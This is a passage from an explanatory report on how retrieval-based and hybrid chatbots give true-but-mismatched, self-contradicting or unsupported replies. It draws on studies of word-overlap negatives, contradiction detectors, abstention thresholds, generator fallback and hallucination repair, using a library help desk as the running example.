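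| Who is speaking | "I'll keep it at the desk for you." | the librarian who wrote it | a program |

The reply about the fine takes for granted that the user has one, without stating it. This is called a presupposition, and it could lead a user with an expired card to look for a fine that doesn't exist.

Replies that use "I" are a particular problem in scraped pools. Roller and colleagues print a sample of their human training conversations, in which one person mentions a son who flies kites and collects bugs, like other eight-year-olds, and the other has a 12-year-old who plays football. If a retriever picked one of these lines from its pool, the chatbot would falsely claim to have a son.

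Writers can make a stored reply less dependent on context by including the context in it. "The main library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturdays" is true no matter who receives it. It is still the wrong answer for someone asking about the science branch, but they can see that it is about another building.

Sometimes the user hasn't supplied the context either. A person who asks "When do you close?" may have one library branch in mind without naming it. The best stored reply is then a question, such as "Which library do you mean?" Kalai and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones.

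In *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) sorted replies that look relevant but are unsuitable into seven kinds. Six were common in retrieval-based systems, and the seventh, garbled language, was common only in generators. Two kinds were common only in retrieval-based systems. One was a reply about the wrong time, such as answering a question about Monday's plans with what the speaker did yesterday. The other was a reply that belonged to the wrong speaker. For example, a job applicant is asked what starting salary they would expect and offers to pay extra for overtime. An employer could sensibly say that, which is how such a line gets into a pool of stored replies.

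### Replies that share the question's words

The wrong replies that retrievers train on are usually random, so most are off topic. A network can reject them by topic alone, so it may learn little about whether an on-topic reply answers the question. At the help desk, someone asking about Saturday's closing time is most likely to be misled by other replies about closing times.

An early sign of this appeared in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), which introduced a collection of conversations between people playing made-up characters. Retrieval-based models did better when they trained with reworded character descriptions instead of the originals. The study suggests the rewording may have forced them to learn more than "trivial word overlap".

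Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) built a direct test, DailyDialog++, in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*. Annotators took 11,429 excerpts from everyday conversations and wrote five wrong replies to each that deliberately borrowed its words or ideas. In one excerpt, a speaker boasts that doing 30 push-ups a minute is "a piece of cake". One wrong reply offers the other person a piece of cake before the gym. Each excerpt also had five good replies, and a model had to decide whether each reply was suitable, so guessing would be right half the time.

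| Model | Accuracy with random wrong replies | Accuracy with word-sharing wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| DEB | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB, trained on both kinds | 88.7% | 92.7% |

The researchers first trained their own model, DEB, on more than 650 million Reddit exchanges. This raised its accuracy from 72.7% to 84.2% when the wrong replies were random, but only from 58.1% to 59.8% when they shared words with the conversation. The wrong replies in the Reddit training were also random, so the model learned to recognize the topic but learned little about whether a reply fit the conversation.

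DEB accepted 87.9% of the good replies, so its accuracy of 66.8% implies that it accepted about 54% of the wrong replies that shared words with the conversation. When the researchers reversed the word order of the good replies, turning them into gibberish, DEB still accepted 60% of them.

Sai and colleagues tested models that grade replies, but models that choose replies have the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues gave a poly-encoder one good reply and five wrong ones from the same collection. It picked the good reply 84.9% of the time when the wrong ones were random and 68.4% of the time when they shared words with the conversation.

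Training the poly-encoder on harder examples, wrong replies that people had written for the purpose, raised its accuracy on the hard test to 84.7% but lowered it on the easy test to 83.1%. Writing such replies by hand is expensive, so the researchers also generated some. One method blanked out words in a relevant reply and had a language model fill them in to suit a different conversation, which brought accuracy on the hard test to 75.8%. Another had a model reply to a different conversation using keywords from the original one, or related words, and reached 78.8%.

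The handwritten training examples and the test came from the same exercise, so some of the improvement may reflect the annotators' habits. A help desk would do better to write its own plausible wrong answers, such as weeknight hours for a question about Saturday.

These models are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current language model would choose between the same replies. The testing method is still used in *DRE* (2025), which combines small and large language models to grade replies. Each conversation comes with five good replies and five wrong ones that share words with it.

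### Contradicting an earlier reply

A reply can suit the latest question but contradict something the chatbot wrote earlier. In one conversation from *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020), a chatbot describes itself as a stay-at-home mom, but when asked how many kids it has, it replies that it doesn't have any yet. This can easily happen with a pool of scraped replies, because the two replies could come from different people and each be true of the person who wrote it.

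Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, measured how often a retriever contradicted its own character description. For each test question it ranked 31 replies that people had written: the real one, ten that agreed with the description, ten that contradicted it and ten at random. The researchers then added a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and lowered the scores of replies that it flagged:

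new score = old score − λ × (top score − k-th score) × confidence that the reply contradicts the description

With λ set to 1 and k to 10, a top-ranked reply that certainly contradicted the description would have its score lowered to that of the tenth-ranked reply. For a character who loved country music, the retriever had originally ranked first a reply expressing dislike of it. The penalty moved replies that expressed a liking for country to the top.

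| Subject of the description | First choice was a contradiction | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What the character has, such as pets | 32.5% | 9.0% |
| What the character likes | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| The character's attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% |

Picking blindly from the 31 replies would produce a contradiction 32% of the time, so the retriever was no better than chance at avoiding contradictions on the first subject. It avoided most of the random replies but was much worse at telling apart replies about the same thing, such as "I have a dog" and "I don't have a dog."

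The penalty helped less in live conversations. People chatted with each version 100 times and marked its contradictions. Adjusted for how strict each marker was, the estimated rate fell from 25% to 16%, with uncertainties of eight and six points, so the true improvement could be quite small. Welleck and colleagues also built the second model's training sentence pairs in the same way as the test, which probably made the results in the table better than they would be elsewhere.

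Newer models didn't solve the problem by themselves. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) tested three of them in a similar way and found them "highly insensitive to contradictions". When the character was a blonde girl with short hair, one model's top choice was a reply saying she had brown hair.

A conversation keeps growing, unlike a character description of a few sentences. To study how speakers contradict their earlier messages, Nie and colleagues had online workers continue 17,713 conversations so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had written. They also collected 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which ended in a contradiction. Some of the chatbots were retrieval-based, but Nie and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

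The researchers compared two kinds of detector. One took in the whole conversation at once. The other compared the last message with each of the speaker's earlier messages in turn and used the highest probability of a contradiction:

| Test | Whole conversation at once | One pair of messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Conversations with chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
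| Contradicted messages removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

For the last test, the researchers deleted the earlier messages that the final one contradicted, so no contradiction remained. The first detector still reported one about two times in three. It had evidently learned how people write when asked to contradict themselves, and was relying on that instead of the conversation.

Even the better detector would be an imprecise filter. Only 381 of the 8,933 messages in the chatbot conversations were real contradictions. The detector caught 74% of them, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictions. A help desk that blocked every flagged reply would therefore discard about three harmless replies for each contradiction it stopped. It would also need another reply to send, and the pool may not contain a suitable one.

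### When the pool has no answer

How often a true stored reply is the wrong answer depends on how many questions the pool covers and whether the system can decline to answer. Suppose users send a help desk 1,000 questions, and the pool holds a right answer for 800. The retriever finds that answer for 90% of the 800, or 720 questions. It picks a wrong reply for the other 80, and any reply to the 200 questions the pool doesn't cover is also wrong. If the system always replies, 280 of its replies are wrong, even if every sentence in the pool is true as written.

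Now suppose the staff set a threshold, and the system abstains whenever the best reply's score falls below it. The threshold stops 238 of the wrong replies, but also 72 of the right ones:

| | Always replies | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 720 | 648 |
| Wrong | 280 | 42 |
| Unanswered | 0 | 310 |
| Error rate among answers | 28% | 6.1% |

With the threshold, 42 of the 690 answers are wrong, an error rate of about 6%, which is less than a quarter of what it was. But almost a third of users now get no answer, and fewer users get a right answer than before.

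The threshold is an improvement only if wrong answers do enough harm. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining scores zero, the system scores 720 − 280c when it always replies and 648 − 42c with the threshold. The threshold is better if c is more than 72 ÷ 238, or about 0.3, so it is worth having even if a wrong closing time does only a third as much harm as a right one does good.

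The example assumes that the threshold stops 85% of the wrong replies and only 10% of the right ones, but real scores may not separate them so well. DEB accepted about 54% of the wrong replies that shared words with the conversation and rejected 12% of the good ones. At those rates, the help desk would give about 633 right answers and 152 wrong ones, an error rate of 19%. Not every wrong reply at a help desk would be that hard to detect, but many could be if the pool is full of similar replies about opening hours and fees.

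A threshold also tends to block good replies that answer indirectly. Gupta and colleagues found that their models gave such replies low scores. When somebody asks whether you will join them at a concert, "It is supposed to rain this week" is a sensible reply, but connecting the two takes some knowledge of the world. "All university buildings close on December 24" could get a low score for the same reason as an answer to "Can I study there on Christmas Day?"

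Writing more replies lets the system answer more users with a lower error rate. If the staff raise coverage from 800 questions to 900 and everything else stays the same, the system with the original threshold gives 729 right answers and about 29 wrong ones, so the error rate falls to under 4%. The real gain could be smaller, because retrieval may get harder as the pool fills up with similar replies. The staff can use the unanswered questions to decide what to write next.

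### Falling back on a generator

A system can pass the question to a generator instead of abstaining. At Haptik, Tammewar and colleagues added a generator to their hand-built reminder system. If no stored phrase was similar enough to the user's message, a neural network wrote the reply. The network could handle spellings such as "Can u plz wake me up" and messages that mixed Hindi and English.

Over five days of real use, the share of conversations that finished without help from a human agent rose from 69.2% to 77.1%. This share measures whether the system set or canceled the reminder, but the study didn't count false statements.

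Some of the generator's mistakes were new. When a user wished it a happy Mahashivratri, it replied with wishes for Diwali, a different Hindu festival. It also wrote "Good Morning" at any hour and was inconsistent about its own gender, because it had learned from both male and female assistants' messages. The last two faults resemble mismatches. "Good Morning" was fine when an assistant typed it, but the model repeated it without regard to the time of day. A generator can therefore reintroduce invented content while still giving mismatched replies.

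The engineers limited the damage by handing the conversation to a person if the generator wrote too many replies in a row, or too many like "Sorry I cannot help you with that". This is reasonable for a company that already employs human agents, but a library desk has nobody to take over when it is closed for the night.

Suppose the help desk in the invented example uses a generator as a fallback for all 310 of the remaining questions, and it gets 70% of them right. The help desk now gives 865 right answers, the most so far, and 135 wrong ones. Its error rate is 13.5%, more than double the rate with the threshold alone, and the new errors can include made-up closing times. The 70% figure may be optimistic, because the staff never wrote about many of the questions that reach the generator. If the library's web pages don't cover them either, RAG has nothing useful to fetch.

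### Copying passages from documents

A system can answer more questions without a generator by copying passages from documents. Recski and colleagues do this with research papers, using an open-source program called VerbatimRAG. Nobody has to write a reply for each question, but the program still has to select the words to show, which is much like choosing a reply.

On 100 pairs of a query and a section of a paper, the researchers' best extractor, a small model they had trained for the task, had an F1 score of 53.6. F1 combines the share of selected words that annotators had marked with the share of all marked words that the model found. The best large language model they tried scored 48.7. Another, instructed to select whole paragraphs, found 73% of the marked words, but only 34% of what it selected was marked.

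One query was for the number of training examples left after downsampling (discarding some of the data) in research on detecting hate speech. The retriever found a section full of statistics about a hate-speech dataset, but none concerned downsampling. The best extractor correctly returned nothing. Four others returned passages on details such as the dataset's size, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the answer.

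The best extractor returned nothing for 60 of the 100 sections. Only 53 were irrelevant, so it must have missed at least seven useful ones. Raising its threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 meant that 70.1% of the words it selected were marked, up from 65.4%, but it found 38.0% of the marked words, down from 45.4%. This tradeoff is much worse than the one in the invented example.

The scores are low partly because the task is hard for people. For a query about the parser, the program that analyzes sentence structure, all five retrieved sections used the right vocabulary, and the annotators had to work through the algorithms before deciding that two were relevant. In one of those two, they marked only one sentence, 92 of about 4,700 characters. The annotators were the researchers themselves, and the test had only 20 different queries. Nobody measured how closely two annotators would agree, so another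 expert might have marked different words.

### Swapping in a source sentence

Copied text can also repair a generated answer. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) split 916 RAG answers, all flagged by a detector, into 7,926 claims. A language model compared each claim with the source. The researchers then tried three fixes for the 3,014 claims that appeared unsupported: deleting them, replacing them with the source text that shared the most words, or having another model rewrite them. If a replacement failed a further check, the program deleted the claim.

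Replacement sometimes worked well. One answer said that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source didn't give the date. The program substituted the source's sentence about the 15 years, which removed the invented date and kept the rest.

One restaurant description included an unsupported claim that the ambiance was "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". The program replaced it with a complaint from the source that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The replacement was an exact quotation, so it could pass any check for invented content. But a reader who wanted to know about the atmosphere would learn about the menu instead, and the swap still counted as retained content under the study's measures.

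| Repair | Answers still judged to contain a hallucination | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 100% |
| Delete | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Replace with source text | 61.9% | 71.6% |
| Rewrite | 65.2% | 79.3% |

A language model made these judgments, more strictly than human annotators did. Before any repair, it found hallucinations in 74% of the answers that the annotators had considered clean. Two other models gave very different percentages but ranked the three repairs in the same order, with deletion first. Deletion also left the reader with the least information. The measure doesn't count whether a reply answers the question, so a program could get a perfect score by deleting everything. Such a measure would also overrate CTRL, which often copied its source without responding to the other speaker.

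The repairs also affected sound claims. Where Mulakkayala and colleagues could compare the program's decisions with human annotations, only 40% of the claims it marked as unsupported overlapped with anything the annotators marked. It edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators considered clean, so it probably removed some true and relevant sentences or replaced them with quotations about something else.
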